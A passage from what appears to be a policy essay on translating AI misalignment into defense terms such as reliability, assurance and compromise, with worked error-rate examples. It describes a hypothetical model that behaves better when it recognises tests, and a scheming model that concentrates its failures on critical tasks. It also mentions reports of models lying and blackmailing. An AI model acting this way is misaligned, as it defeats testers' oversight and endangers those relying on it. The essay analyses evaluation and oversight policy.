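If the official calls the model unassured, the agency also tests it in field exercises. Its error rate there is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent, so it fails. The agency has found the errors but may not know their cause, since testers could reasonably blame the harder messages used in the exercises. They might then ask the developer to retrain the model on the exercises. If the retraining only taught the model to recognize exercises as well as it recognizes laboratory tests, its error rate in exercises would fall to 0.5 percent and it would pass, but it would still invent details in 5 percent of real summaries. To find the cause, testers would need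 to present the same messages with and without signs of a test. They could also monitor the model in use and compare its summaries with the original messages.

An official who suspects that the model is compromised calls in investigators. They confirm that the agency's copy matches the developer's, examine who had access to it, and check the training data for anything an enemy might have added. They find nothing because no enemy was involved. Searching for a hidden trigger might work better, since changing one detail of the situation at a time could reveal that the model behaves differently in tests. But if the investigators attributed this difference to an enemy, they might replace the model with a fresh copy from the developer, which would have the same flaw.

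| Description | Test | Would it find the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Count errors in the laboratory | No, the model passes |
| Unassured | Realistic exercises, then monitoring in use | It finds the errors, but may miss the cause |
| Compromised | Check copies, access and training data | No, there is no intruder |
| Compromised | Search for a hidden trigger | Possibly, but investigators may blame an enemy |

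The official's choice of word could also affect how closely the agency monitors the model after the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a misleading test can leave a model without adequate monitoring. The agency might stop checking summaries against the original messages, which was its best chance of catching the errors.

### An audience, and what it hears

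Defense language has helped connect alignment research with institutions that can pay for it. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard assessments of AI models, and requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before purchase. It also allows the Secretary to establish research institutes on AI for national security, which could build realistic test environments. Apollo Research (2025) connects these provisions with its work on misalignment. The provisions are already law, unlike the Senate bills that mention loss of control, but the officials who write the standards could decide to test only for ordinary errors.

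Plain engineering terms can also prevent a misunderstanding. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that reports of models lying and blackmailing people are easy to misread as evidence that AI systems are evil or plotting. A program manager can reject an unreliable product without deciding whether it is either.

Describing misalignment as a failure rate loses the distinction between random failures and failures concentrated on critical tasks. Suppose a model handles 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are critical, and fails 10 times, a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the failures are random, the chance that any of them affects a critical task is only about 1 percent. A scheming model could fail the same number of times and ruin all 10 critical tasks. Both models would meet a contract that allowed a failure rate of 0.1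 percent. Apollo Research's broad definition of reliability includes what a model tends to do, but a contract that reduced reliability to a single number would leave that out.

Describing misalignment as tampering conveys that a system may work against its operators, but it misleads readers about where the problem started. Officials might trust an American developer's model because nobody had altered it since training, even though the flaw in the example came from that training.

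Assurance loses the least of the three because it requires evidence about real conditions without assuming a particular cause. It still has to be supplemented by security, since testers in ordinary operational testing look for the enemy outside the system. CNAS recommends an exercise in which a red team plays the misaligned model, which would fill much of that gap.

Advocates could use the word "alignment" instead of translating it, but officials might not understand it as researchers do. The Pentagon's AI glossary defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. Its January 2026 AI strategy does not define the word, but concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as CNAS notes.

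### Whether assurance speeds deployment

Better assurance might lead the Pentagon to use AI sooner and more widely. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers have redefined safety terms in ways that already help justify faster military adoption at lower standards. Some supporters of testing openly present it as an aid to adoption. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, argue that American dominance in AI depends on breakthroughs in understanding, testing and securing the most advanced systems. CNAS expects pressure to give models more data and authority as they improve, and confidence in their alignment would make that pressure harder to resist.

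Wider use can outweigh the benefit of a safer model. If better testing reduces harmful errors from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 4,000, but the Pentagon then gives the model ten times as many tasks, the model makes 2.5 times as many harmful errors.

Advocates can reply that the Pentagon has already decided to move quickly, so without better tests it would deploy models that nobody had examined properly. Testing can also lead an agency to reject a model or remove some of its permissions. This reply is good if a failed test stops a deployment. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Apollo Research's proposal to set expectations before testing would make it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. An agency could also limit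 the total number of harmful errors it will accept. In the example, it could use the model for ten times as many tasks only if the error rate fell to 1 in 10,000.
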